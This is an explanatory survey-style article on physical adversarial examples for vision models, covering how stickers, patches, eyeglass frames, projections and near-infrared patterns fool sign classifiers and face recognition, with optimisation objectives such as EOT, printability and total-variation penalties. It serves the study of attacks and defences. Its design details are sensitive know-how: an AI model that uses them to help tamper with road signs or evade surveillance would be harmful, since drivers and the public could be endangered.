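# Effectiveness and stealthiness as separate goals of physical adversarial examples

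## What physical adversarial examples are

A physical adversarial example is a real object, marking or light pattern designed to make a machine-learning model misinterpret what a sensor captures. Printed eyeglass frames can make a face-recognition system misidentify the wearer, and a few stickers can make a road-sign classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Researchers study such objects because models now process camera images in cars, entry systems and video surveillance, and an attacker can change what the camera captures without access to the software. Some of this research aims to cause errors reliably under real conditions, while other work aims to keep people from noticing anything wrong.

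### Adversarial examples in digital images

The idea began with image files. To a computer an image x is a long list of numbers, one for the strength of each colour at each pixel, and a model f turns that list into an output f(x). An adversarial example x′ is the original image plus a perturbation δ:

x′ = x + δ, such that f(x′) ≠ y

where y is the correct answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term. They searched for the smallest δ that would produce a label of their choosing, and for every network and every sample they tried they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

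Most of the models under attack are classifiers or detectors. A classifier gives one label to a whole image. A detector searches a larger scene, draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box. An attacker can therefore also try to stop the detector from drawing a box around an object, which is called a hiding attack. An attack that fools a classifier may not fool a detector. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign and cropped each photograph to the sign by hand before giving it to a classifier. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues then showed that the best detectors of the time still recognised the sign. Eykholt's group later extended its method to a detector.

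A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. In face recognition, these are called impersonation and dodging. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2, so the same object scores 82% as a targeted attack and 98% as an untargeted one. Targeted attacks are harder but can do more specific damage, such as making a car speed up at a stop sign, an example given in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025).

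Attackers also differ in what they know. In the white-box setting, they have the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate how to change each pixel. In the black-box setting, they can only submit inputs and look at outputs. In the grey-box setting, they have partial knowledge of the model. An attacker without access often relies on transfer, designing the perturbation on one model and hoping that it works on another. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that perturbations transfer fairly often. The threat model is the set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and about who is watching.

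Digital attacks usually have a perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. A common budget limits the ℓ∞ norm of δ, written ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8. For example, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Changing a single value by 9 would exceed the budget, even if the rest of the image stayed the same.

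Such small changes can matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with a unit that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average size m and the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by εmn. This increase grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still moves by only ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε at 8/255 and an average weight size of 0.01, the total rises by about 47, while each value moves by roughly 3% of its range.

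Researchers also used the budget as a proxy for whether people would notice the change. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) photographed printouts of such images and stopped at 16/255 because they judged that people would see at most a little noise. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) still used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255.

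### From file to object and back

A digital attack alters pixels after the camera has formed an image. A physical attack intervenes earlier, on the object or in the imaging process itself, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, explain. The perturbation therefore has to travel out of the computer and back in. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision*, divide the journey into four steps: design, manufacture, capture and attack. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, put it into a formula:

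x′ = x + R(M(δ), c)

Here M stands for manufacture, R for the sensor's recapture of the result, and c for the conditions during recapture. The attacker chooses δ and partly controls M. The rest depends mostly on the weather, the camera, and whoever is holding the camera or driving the vehicle that carries it.

The attacker designs the perturbation on a computer, using software that adjusts it until the model errs on sample images. The perturbation must stay on the object, unlike in digital attacks, because the attacker does not control the background, which changes as the camera moves. Nothing has distorted the pattern at this stage, but the simulated conditions may not match the real ones. Designers try to narrow this gap by optimising over many simulated views at once, a method called expectation over transformation.

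Manufacturing mainly damages colour and fine detail. Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, and Athalye and colleagues found that colour accuracy varied from one 3D print to the next. Wang and colleagues add that low-resolution printers lose detail and that smoother paper keeps more of it. One response is to work from a printer's measured colour range, as *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) does for decals meant for cameras looking almost straight down.

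Next, a camera captures the object, and most of the variation enters at this step. At a greater distance the object covers fewer pixels, and neighbouring details merge. An oblique angle squeezes the pattern in one direction. Light and shadow shift its colours, movement blurs it, and the sensor adds noise. Kurakin and colleagues artificially applied several of these distortions to adversarial versions of 1,000 images, made with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and counted how many the model then classified correctly again. Changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the examples from two of their methods and fewer than 20% from the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80 or 90% for the methods that made the subtlest perturbations. This is probably because a brightness change shifts all the pixels together, whereas blur removes the small differences between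 neighbouring pixels that a subtle perturbation depends on.

In the last step, the captured image goes to the model, usually after software has cropped and resized it. The crop can affect the result. In Eykholt and colleagues' study, one set of stickers produced the intended label in every stationary test with hand-made crops, but in only about 70% of cases when the crop was partly random. A single wrong output also doesn't amount to a system-level effect, such as a car failing to stop. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to classify only some video frames and take a majority vote before acting. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that researchers should judge attacks on surveillance against the whole pipeline, because these systems track people over time and may combine visible and infrared cameras.

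### What carries the perturbation

The carrier is what holds the perturbation in the physical world. Wei, Tang and colleagues call it the "adversarial medium" and distinguish nine kinds.

| Carrier | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker | It adheres to an object and may cover all of it. | Printed eyeglass frames |
| Patch | It takes up a small area, on an object or near it. | A printed disc beside a banana |
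| Clothing | The fabric bears the pattern. | A T-shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector |
| Image | The perturbation runs across a whole printed picture. | A photograph printed on office paper |
| Light | A light source or a shadow puts the pattern on the object. | A projector or laser pointer |
| Camera | The attack exploits the way a camera forms its image. | The rolling-shutter effect |
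| Thermal material | It changes the heat pattern that an infrared camera records. | Warming and cooling pastes |
| Makeup | Cosmetics put the pattern on a face. | Makeup for impersonation |
| 3D-printed object | The object itself bears the perturbation on every side. | The turtle |

The distinction between stickers and patches is slight, and many authors use "adversarial patch" for any perturbation confined to a limited area, regardless of how visible its content is.

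### How one requirement became two

In a digital image, the small budget for δ kept the change hard to see, and the change reached the model intact because the file was fed in directly. On a physical object, a small δ may fail because the camera's sensor may not register a change of a few brightness levels, which Eykholt and colleagues describe as a physical limit on imperceptibility. A larger change that everyone can see may still arouse no suspicion if it looks ordinary. The stickers in their attack imitated graffiti, which people expect on road signs and ignore.

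Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues set out both requirements as early as 2016 in *Accessorize to a Crime*, the paper that presented the eyeglass frames. A person in front of a face-recognition camera controls only their own appearance, and lighting, pose and distance affect the system's input, so the researchers wanted attacks that were "physically realizable". Because bystanders can see a disguise, they also wanted the attacks to be "inconspicuous", meaning that people would either fail to perceive the manipulation or take it for something natural. They argued that an attack nobody notices will survive a cursory investigation and lets the wearer blame the recognition failure on chance.

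Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, deliberately dropped that second requirement. When they placed a conspicuous printed sticker on a table next to a banana, a standard classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. They argued that many models run without anyone checking each input, and that a person who notices the patch may take it for art. In a follow-up to the eyeglasses work, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) treated robustness and inconspicuousness as separate objectives. They accepted that someone unlocking a phone may not need to be inconspicuous, unlike someone at an airport where staff watch the cameras. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) also listed imperceptibility and robustness as two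 factors.

Wang and colleagues still include naturalness in their definition of a physical adversarial example, though they loosen it from a tiny numerical change to something "perceptible but not conspicuous". Read strictly, their definition would exclude Brown's patch, which most of the field regards as a founding case. A cleaner definition would require only the error, leaving robust effectiveness and stealthiness as goals that an attack may meet to different degrees. Robust effectiveness is how reliably the attack causes the intended error across the physical conditions it will encounter. Stealthiness is how likely the attack is to escape the notice or suspicion of a specified observer.

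Recent work mostly follows this division. *AdvScene* (2026) presents research on stealthiness and naturalness as parallel to research on robustness. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) notes that robust physical attacks often need visible changes, which researchers then try to make look natural. Experiments can also measure the two goals separately. *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (2024) tests robustness by photographing its examples from several distances and angles, and stealthiness by computing how closely the altered image resembles the clean one.

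Researchers usually measure effectiveness by the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack causes the intended error. Eykholt and colleagues count only camera positions from which the model classifies the unaltered sign correctly, so the rate excludes mistakes the model would have made without the attack.

Suppose an attacker tests two stickers on the same stop sign. With a brightly coloured sticker, the classifier reports a speed limit in 90 of 100 photographs, but every passer-by notices the tampering. With a faint sticker, close to the sign's own red, the classifier makes the same mistake in 30 of 100 photographs and nobody notices the sticker. The bright sticker is more robustly effective, and the faint one is stealthier. The success rates measure only how often each sticker fools the classifier, not how noticeable it is to people.

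These numbers are invented, and real results can show the opposite. In Eykholt and colleagues' stationary tests, a faint perturbation printed on a full-size poster of a stop sign produced the intended label from all 15 camera positions, while clearly visible graffiti-style stickers on a real sign did so from 10. The comparison is imperfect because the poster could alter the sign's entire surface and the stickers only part of it. Still, it is enough reason not to assume that the more visible attack works better.

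## Robust effectiveness as a goal

An attack success rate means little without the conditions behind it. Athalye and colleagues measured their turtle's 82% over many viewpoints. From the most favourable one alone the figure might have been higher, but it would have described only that viewpoint. They defined the quantity they wanted to measure as an average over conditions:

E[ C(t(x′), ŷ) ], with t drawn from T

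In this formula, x′ is the altered object, t is one set of viewing conditions, such as a particular distance, angle and brightness, and t(x′) is the image that reaches the model under those conditions. C equals 1 if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, ŷ, and 0 if it doesn't. For an untargeted attack, C equals 1 for any wrong answer. T describes which conditions occur and how often, and E takes the average over them. The result is the probability that the attack works under conditions drawn at random from T, which precisely defines robust effectiveness against one model.

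### The parts of the goal

An attack has to cause an error and keep causing it as distance, angle and light change. If the attacker has no access to the target model, the attack must also transfer from the model used to design it.

Causing a misclassification can be hard even under mild conditions. When Sharif and colleagues tested printed eyeglass frames, the face recognition system misidentified one wearer as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time, but another as the actor Clive Owen only 16.13% of the time. Pose, distance and lighting varied little in these tests, so the gap probably had more to do with the faces than with the imaging conditions.

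*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* separates three kinds of generalisation: across models, across physical environments and across images. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Brown and colleagues designed a patch on five classifiers, and it made one of them report a toaster in a real photograph. When they tried the printed patch on another company's phone app, it worked only if it filled a significant part of the picture. Generalisation across images matters most for patches, because an attacker may put a patch into a scene that was not used to design it.

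Surveys differ in which goals they list for physical attacks. Wei, Tang and colleagues list effectiveness, stealthiness and robustness, and call the difficulty of achieving all three the "physical adversarial attack trilemma". They call an attack effective if it degrades the model's performance and is easy to carry out, and robust if it keeps working when the environment or the model changes. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) lists transfer to other models as a separate, fourth criterion.

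Effectiveness and robustness can be distinguished, but they are hard to separate in practice. Every physical test takes place at some distance and in some light, so effectiveness without robustness is a success rate over a narrow range of conditions. For example, a projector or laser pointer can launch an attack almost instantly, but strong ambient light washes out the pattern, as Wei, Tang and colleagues point out. Such an attack is effective in a dim room without being robust. The same survey discusses the road-sign stickers under both effectiveness and robustness, and it cites their success "under various environmental conditions" in the discussion of effectiveness.

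The term "robust effectiveness" covers both effectiveness and robustness, since both concern what the model outputs. Stealthiness remains separate because it concerns what an observer notices. A good average can hide complete failure at one distance or on one model, so studies that report a combined figure still need to report results for each distance and model.

### Expectation over transformation

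A basic digital attack searches for the image that makes the model most confident in the wrong answer, within a perturbation budget. It does so for one fixed image, and a slight rotation may undo the result. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, the method that Athalye and colleagues introduced, includes the changing conditions in the search itself. Its core is this objective:

maximise over x′: E[ log P(ŷ | t(x′)) ], with t drawn from T

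The symbols mean the same as before, except that log P(ŷ | t(x′)) has replaced C. P(ŷ | t(x′)) is the probability that the model assigns to the wanted answer for the image t(x′). Its logarithm is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. The replacement is useful because the probability changes gradually and can show whether a small change to the pattern has helped, while C can only be 0 or 1 and usually stays the same after such a change.

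The software cannot check every possible condition, so at each step it samples some random transformations and calculates, for each one, how changing each pixel would affect the log-probability. It then averages the results and adjusts the pattern slightly in the direction that helps most. For a three-dimensional object, each transformation wraps the pattern around a digital model of the object and renders it in a random pose. The calculation requires white-box access to the target model or a substitute.

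An invented example shows the effect of the averaging. A designer is choosing between two patterns for a sticker that will be seen under three equally common viewing conditions. The first three rows give the probability that the model assigns to the answer the designer wants.

| Viewing condition | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Close, head-on, in daylight | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Close, from the side | 0.20 | 0.60 |
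| Far away, at dusk | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Average probability | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Average natural logarithm (the EOT score) | −1.54 | −0.49 |

Pattern B has the higher score over all three conditions (−0.49, against −1.54 for pattern A), but a designer who tested only the head-on view would choose A. If the model reports any answer whose probability is above one half, A works in one condition and B works in all three.

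The outcome depends on the choice of T. If 90% of the photographs were head-on and each of the other conditions made up 5%, A would score −0.25 and B −0.38, so A would win. EOT finds a pattern that suits the conditions its designer expects, so if those expectations are wrong, the pattern may not suit the actual conditions.

The score also differs from the success rate. A third pattern with probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.01 would work in two of the three conditions, yet its average logarithm would be −1.61, slightly worse than that of pattern A, which works in only one, because the logarithm heavily penalises near-total failure. This penalty pushes the search towards patterns that work at least moderately well in every condition, but researchers still have to count successes separately.

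For their printed objects, Athalye and colleagues let T include rotation to any angle, brighter and darker lighting, camera noise and errors in the printed colours. Camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 in the renderer's units. They state that the method gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution, so the turtle's 82% result is little help in predicting how a classifier would label it from across a car park.

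Widening T generally requires a larger perturbation. A pattern that must work after rotation, shifting and rescaling, for instance, generally needs a larger perturbation than one that must work after rotation alone. If T is too wide, no solution exists. For example, no pattern can work after a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

### Printability and smoothness

The search for an adversarial pattern may settle on colours that a printer cannot produce or details that a camera cannot capture. Sharif and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the objective for their eyeglass frames, one for unprintable colours and one for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. The frames cover about 6.5% of the pixels in a face image, according to *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020).

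The colour penalty is the non-printability score, or NPS. Eykholt and colleagues give it as:

NPS = Σ over c of ( Π over q of |c − q| )

Here c is a colour in the pattern, q is a colour in the printable set, and |c − q| is the distance between them. The formula multiplies together each pattern colour's distances to all the printable colours (Π), then adds up the products (Σ). If a pattern colour is in the printable set, one of its distances is zero, so its product is zero and it adds no penalty. Guesmi and colleagues give a version that instead adds up each colour's distance to the nearest printable colour.

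The product and nearest-colour versions can rank colours differently. For example, a printer might produce only two shades of grey, 0.2 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A mid-grey of 0.5 is 0.3 away from both, so its product is 0.09. Pure white is 0.8 and 0.2 away, so its product is 0.16, a larger penalty than mid-grey's. The nearest-colour version penalises mid-grey more, because its nearest printable shade is 0.3 away and white's is only 0.2 away. Both versions give zero to any printable colour.

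The NPS formula compares only colours, so it would not register blur or lost detail. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) therefore describes NPS too broadly when it says that NPS quantifies the loss of quality between the digital pattern and its physical form.

The smoothness penalty, called total variation, deals with fine detail. For a pattern p with pixels in rows i and columns j, it is:

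TV(p) = Σ √( (p(i+1, j) − p(i, j))² + (p(i, j+1) − p(i, j))² )

Each term measures how much a pixel differs from the one below it and the one to its right. In a row of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, the total is 3. The same values rearranged as 0, 0, 1, 1 give a total of 1. The second pattern is more likely to remain visible in a blurry photograph because its light and dark areas are wider.

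Both penalties mainly help the pattern survive printing and photography. A sticker that is half bright pink and half bright green could score well on both if the printer can produce the two colours, because the only sharp change is at the border. Passers-by would still see it immediately. Guesmi and colleagues give total variation a second purpose, which is to make a pattern more plausible, since natural images also consist largely of smooth areas. A smooth pattern may look less suspicious than coloured static, but the formula does not compare it with anything a person would expect to see.

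*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) shows that a later attack, on person detectors, could be designed without considering appearance. The attack minimises a quantity with three parts: the non-printability score, total variation, and the detector's confidence that an object is present. None of these penalises a patch for attracting attention.

Athalye and colleagues handled colour by including random colour errors in T, the distribution of transformations, rather than using a printable palette. The optimised pattern therefore had to tolerate those errors. This suited their 3D printer, which produced inconsistent colours. A palette is suitable when a printer's colours are consistent, but it has to match that printer, and many studies use a generic one.

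*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* tests how restricting a pattern to printable colours affects an attack. On a printed and scanned chart of 216 colours, the printed colours were on average about 46% less vivid than the requested ones. The researchers then optimised decals for vehicle roofs with either the measured colours or an idealised set, keeping all 17 other recorded settings the same. In simulation, the measured colours made the attack stronger on three of six models that label every pixel of an image, but weaker on two of four detectors. Restricting a pattern to printable colours therefore doesn't always weaken it in simulation.

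The same study shows the risk of relying on simulation. Its objective used EOT and simulated printing effects as well as the measured colours, but none of the attacks succeeded when the researchers put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles. The test was small, so the true success rate could have been as high as 13.3%, which is above the simulated rate of 12.1%. The test therefore gives no evidence that the decals work in reality, though it does not show that they work less well than in simulation.

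### Three attacks from 2017

Three projects from 2017 set the pattern for much of the later research. They differed in the kinds of variation their attacks were meant to withstand and in how visible the perturbations could be.

Athalye and colleagues wanted to find out whether an adversarial object could still fool a classifier when the viewpoint changed, since earlier results suggested that it usually would not. They began with 1,000 ordinary images, chose a random wrong label as the target for each, and tested each altered image under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time. Its accuracy fell from 70.0% on the original images to 0.9% on the altered ones.

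They then simulated ten three-dimensional objects with 20 target labels each. The average success rate was 83.4%, though it varied widely between the 200 combinations. Finally, they printed two objects, the turtle and a baseball designed to be classified as espresso. The classifier labeled the baseball as espresso in 59 of 100 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31, and gave the right one in 10. Many of the misses on the two objects were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle or "coffee" for the baseball.

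These objects were supposed to keep their normal appearance. The full objective subtracts a penalty for visible change:

maximise over x′: E[ log P(ŷ | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T

The original object is x, and d measures the difference between the two images in LAB, a colour space in which numerical distance roughly matches the difference people perceive. λ sets how much that difference counts. The researchers reported that many of the changes were imperceptible and others were noticeable, but that the original object was always recognisable.

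Brown and colleagues wanted a single patch that would work in any scene, so they averaged over scenes as well as viewing conditions:

maximise over p: E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The function A takes the patch p, transforms it by t, and pastes it into a photograph x at location l. The average runs over random photographs, locations, rotations and sizes. There is no penalty for visible change because the researchers were not trying to hide the patch. They thought the attack worked because a classifier must choose one label for a photograph that may contain several objects, so the patch only has to be more prominent to the model than everything else in it.

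The researchers digitally tested patches of various sizes on 400 random images per size. In one experiment they designed a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. A patch had to be much larger to reliably fool an unfamiliar model in any scene than to fool a fully accessible model on a single image. Even so, the adversarial patches worked far better than an ordinary picture of a toaster pasted into the scene. The researchers had not optimised the patch for printing, which they suggested might explain its weaker performance on the phone app.

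The road-sign attack of Eykholt and colleagues, called Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, was meant for a camera in an approaching car. Its objective combines most of the parts described so far:

minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(x + a(M·δ)), ŷ) ]

The perturbation is δ, and M is a mask that confines it to chosen areas of the sign. The first term penalises large changes within the mask, and the second penalises unprintable colours. In the third term, x is a photograph of the sign, and the function a shifts and rotates the stickers to match the sign's position in that photograph. J measures how far the output of the classifier f is from the target label ŷ. The images include real photographs taken at different distances, angles and light levels, because the researchers expected synthetic variation alone to miss some physical effects. They also added synthetic variation by randomly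 cropping images and changing their brightness.

The stationary tests used 15 camera positions, up to 40 feet from the sign and up to 60 degrees to the side. One set of black and white stickers, arranged like abstract art, made the classifier report a 45 mph speed limit from every position. The researchers also drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth video frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. A similar set of stickers designed for a second classifier succeeded from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the video frames. These figures count classifier errors, not system-level effects.

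The method also worked on household objects. A single sticker made a general-purpose classifier label a microwave as a phone in nine of ten photographs. A sticker on a coffee mug made the classifier mislabel it in every photograph, and in 71.4% of them the classifier chose the intended label, cash machine.

RP2 is a borderline case for stealthiness. The graffiti-like mask shows that the researchers had human observers in mind, but they chose its shape themselves before the final optimisation, and the objective does not measure how much the result looks like graffiti. Their success rates also measure only the effect on the classifier. RP2 is therefore good evidence of robust effectiveness, but its idea about stealthiness is plausible and untested.

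### What the objective leaves out

Without its added terms, EOT is an average of the model's responses, so a fluorescent sticker and a faint one that produce the same average receive the same score. A search that is free to use any colour will keep a garish pattern if it raises the average even slightly.

A designer who cares about appearance has to add something. Brown and colleagues did so in a side experiment, in which they described a simple constraint for camouflage:

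‖p − p₀‖∞ < ε

A constraint similar to a perturbation budget can keep every value in the patch p within ε of a chosen starting image p₀. In their test, the researchers instead penalised the patch's distance from a tie-dye pattern and gave it the outline of a peace sign. The disguised patch kept much of its ability to fool the classifier.

These additions still capture only part of what an observer would notice. The penalty that Athalye and colleagues used compares images as the classifier receives them, after changes in distance, lighting and noise. Someone holding the turtle could see details that the camera misses. People are also much more likely to wonder about a tie-dye patch on a motorway sign than on a market stall, even though the patch is equally close to its starting image in both places.

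## Stealthiness as a goal

An attack is stealthy only to a particular observer, and researchers who use the word often have different observers in mind. Drivers cannot see a near-infrared pattern projected onto a road sign, because human eyes do not respond to that light, but a car's camera may still record it. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* presents such an attack as stealthy, but it also presents a program that detects the pattern in camera images with an F1 score of up to 99%, which means the program can catch most attacks while raising few false alarms.

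### Five meanings of "stealthy"

Researchers use the word for at least five properties.

| Property | Observer | What the observer fails to do |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptibility | A person who could compare the object with the original | Tell the two apart |
| Naturalness | A person who sees only the altered object | Find it odd |
| Selective activity | Anyone who is not the target, including other cars | Experience the attack's effect |
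| Invisibility to the eye | A person without instruments | See the light or heat that carries the pattern |
| Evasion of detection | A program that screens images for attacks | Raise an alarm |

Imperceptibility is the strictest demand on appearance, but whether a change is perceptible depends on the circumstances. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that people's ability to tell two images apart depends on how long they have to decide and whether they have a reason to look for differences. A driver sees a road sign for a few seconds, while an inspector can spend hours comparing it with a photograph of the original.

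People can judge whether something looks natural without comparing it to an original. Sharif and colleagues wanted their eyeglass frames to seem natural both to people in the room and to anyone watching the camera feed, who may see much less detail. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) asked participants whether an image was "likely to appear in daily life", because asking whether it looked malicious might have made them suspicious. That kind of attack also had to look to people like something other than an ordinary stop sign, since an unaltered stop sign would pass the daily-life test without fooling anyone.

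A selectively active attack works only at certain times or on certain targets. *SLAP* (2020) describes a projector that shines a pattern onto a stop sign so that passing cars fail to detect the sign. People nearby can see the pattern while the projector is on, but the sign returns to normal when the projector is turned off. Other attacks depend on a trigger that affects only one vehicle.

Attacks that use invisible light can also be selective. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) presents a near-infrared display that an attacker can switch on remotely, and tests it on two traffic signs with 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. It proposes several defences, including a camera filter that blocks near-infrared light. However, the equipment that emits invisible light may itself be visible. Sharif and colleagues describe an earlier pair of glasses that used infrared lamps to disrupt face detection,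 and judged them neither inconspicuous nor deniable.

Inconspicuous attacks sometimes also evade detection software. According to *IAP* (2025), several recent defences find adversarial patches by how strongly they stand out, so a less striking patch may get past both people and software. But an attack that gets past one may not get past the other. People did not notice the near-infrared projection, but the detection program caught it. *SLAP* describes a visible projection that defeated existing defences designed for physical attacks, although a defender could hamper the attack by retraining the model on such projections, with some loss of accuracy.

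Panebianco and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, distinguish stealthiness to automatic detection from stealthiness to human inspection. They also point out that preparing an attack can expose the attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker may have to submit many test images to the target model, and a firewall may flag the sudden rise in traffic before any altered object exists.

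### Whether anyone would wear it

For clothing and glasses, stealthiness is separate from aesthetics. Stealthiness depends on what onlookers notice, while aesthetics concerns whether the wearer likes the item enough to want to wear it. Someone may dislike a shapeless beige anorak that attracts little attention, or like a sequinned jacket that attracts a lot of it.

Sharif and colleagues tested their later eyeglass designs by asking 301 people whether each pair was real or generated by an algorithm. This question measures naturalness rather than attractiveness, since a participant could find a pair ugly and still judge it real.

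Aesthetics matters most when people wear the pattern by choice and often. Someone can put up with ugly glasses for ten minutes to get past a checkpoint once, but not every day to avoid face recognition on the way to work.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) lists "camouflage flexibility", the attacker's control over how the pattern looks, as a third property alongside strength and stealthiness. An attacker can use that control to please the wearer or to reassure onlookers. In one of the paper's experiments, a Pikachu logo on a sports jersey made a classifier output "Irish terrier". The logo's stealthiness depends on how common such jerseys are, regardless of whether the wearer finds Pikachu attractive.

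### What the attacker may change

Gilmer and colleagues classify attacks by their "action space", meaning the range of inputs that an attacker may give the model. They distinguish five.

| Action space | What the attacker may do | Example | Matching stealth property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given starting example in ways that no person can detect | None that they found compelling | Imperceptibility |
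| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given starting example in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing broadcast that must get past a copyright filter and stay watchable | None |
| Non-suspicious input | Make any input that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both a camera and guards who do not know the visitor's face | Naturalness |
| Content-constrained input | Make any input that carries certain content | A spam email that still delivers its advertisement | None |
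| Unconstrained input | Make any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone | None |

Only two of the five action spaces require stealth. People pirating a boxing broadcast can crop the picture or film it from a television screen, because their viewers know the stream is pirated and want it to stay up. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone has to make a physical object that fools its sensors, which may be difficult, but nobody is watching. Gilmer and colleagues treat the difficulty of physical construction as separate from the action space.

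A physical attack may fit more than one category. Suppose someone alters a stop sign so that a car misreads it but human drivers still see an ordinary stop sign. The attacker has to start from an existing sign and preserve its content, as in a content-preserving perturbation, but the result also has to look unsuspicious.

The other three stealth properties fit less well. Selective activity has no place in the scheme because an action space describes which inputs are allowed, not when they take effect. A near-infrared pattern on a sign is an indistinguishable change for someone standing beside it but may be obvious to someone watching the camera feed. Because Gilmer and colleagues define indistinguishable and non-suspicious inputs by human judgement, an automated detector fits better as part of the system the attacker has to fool.

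### Limiting the size of the change

The simplest way to design for stealth is to set a hard perturbation budget, but a budget is a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which people would barely notice but which counts as a large change for most images under the usual measures. In a row of pixels that alternate between black (0) and white (255), the shift changes every value by 255, the maximum possible. A small budget would rule out this shift but allow faint static across a clear blue sky, where people might well see it.

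Subtle changes are also hard to reproduce physically. In their first study, Sharif and colleagues calculated changes to whole faces that fooled a recognition system in every digital attempt, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times as much. Duan and colleagues had to let each pixel value change by up to 128/255, about half its range, before a printed pattern of this kind worked in their street-sign test, and it still failed in the jersey test.

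### Trading visibility against effect

Many designs put visibility into the objective instead:

minimise over x′: L_attack(x′) + λ · L_visibility(x′)

Here x′ is the altered object or image. The attack loss L_attack is low when the model makes the intended error, and the visibility loss L_visibility is low when the change is hard to notice by the designer's chosen measure. The weight λ sets how much the visibility loss counts relative to the attack loss. Sharif and colleagues write Szegedy and colleagues' original search in this form, with the size of the perturbation as the visibility loss.

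For example, suppose pattern A has an attack loss of 0.2 and a visibility loss of 5, while pattern B has an attack loss of 1 and a visibility loss of 1. With λ at 0.1, A scores 0.7 and B scores 1.1, so the search selects A, the more effective and more visible pattern. With λ at 0.5, A scores 2.7 and B scores 1.5, so it selects B. The selection changes from A to B at λ = 0.2.

Raising λ therefore pushes the search towards less visible patterns, but it does not cap visibility as a budget does. The search can still produce a highly visible pattern if the gain in the attack loss is large enough. Values of λ are also hard to compare across papers, because different papers measure visibility on different scales.

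Some papers put λ on the attack loss instead of the visibility loss, so raising λ makes the attack stronger and usually easier to see. The two forms are equivalent because only the ratio of the two weights matters. For example, a weight of 2,000 on the attack loss leads to the same pattern as a weight of 1/2,000 on the visibility loss.

### AdvCam and borrowed styles

Duan and colleagues' method, called AdvCam, measures visibility as distance from a style that the attacker chooses. On a stop sign, for example, the pattern can imitate stains, snow or faded paint. The attacker supplies a picture of the object, a picture of the style and a mask that marks the area to alter. The software then minimises:

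L = (L_s + L_c + L_m) + λ · L_adv

The three terms in brackets together form the visibility loss, and L_adv is the attack loss.

The style loss, L_s, compares the pattern with the style picture. The software passes both through a neural network whose layers respond to features such as colours and textures. For each layer it computes a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features occurs together. L_s is the sum of the squared differences between the pattern's tables and the style picture's.

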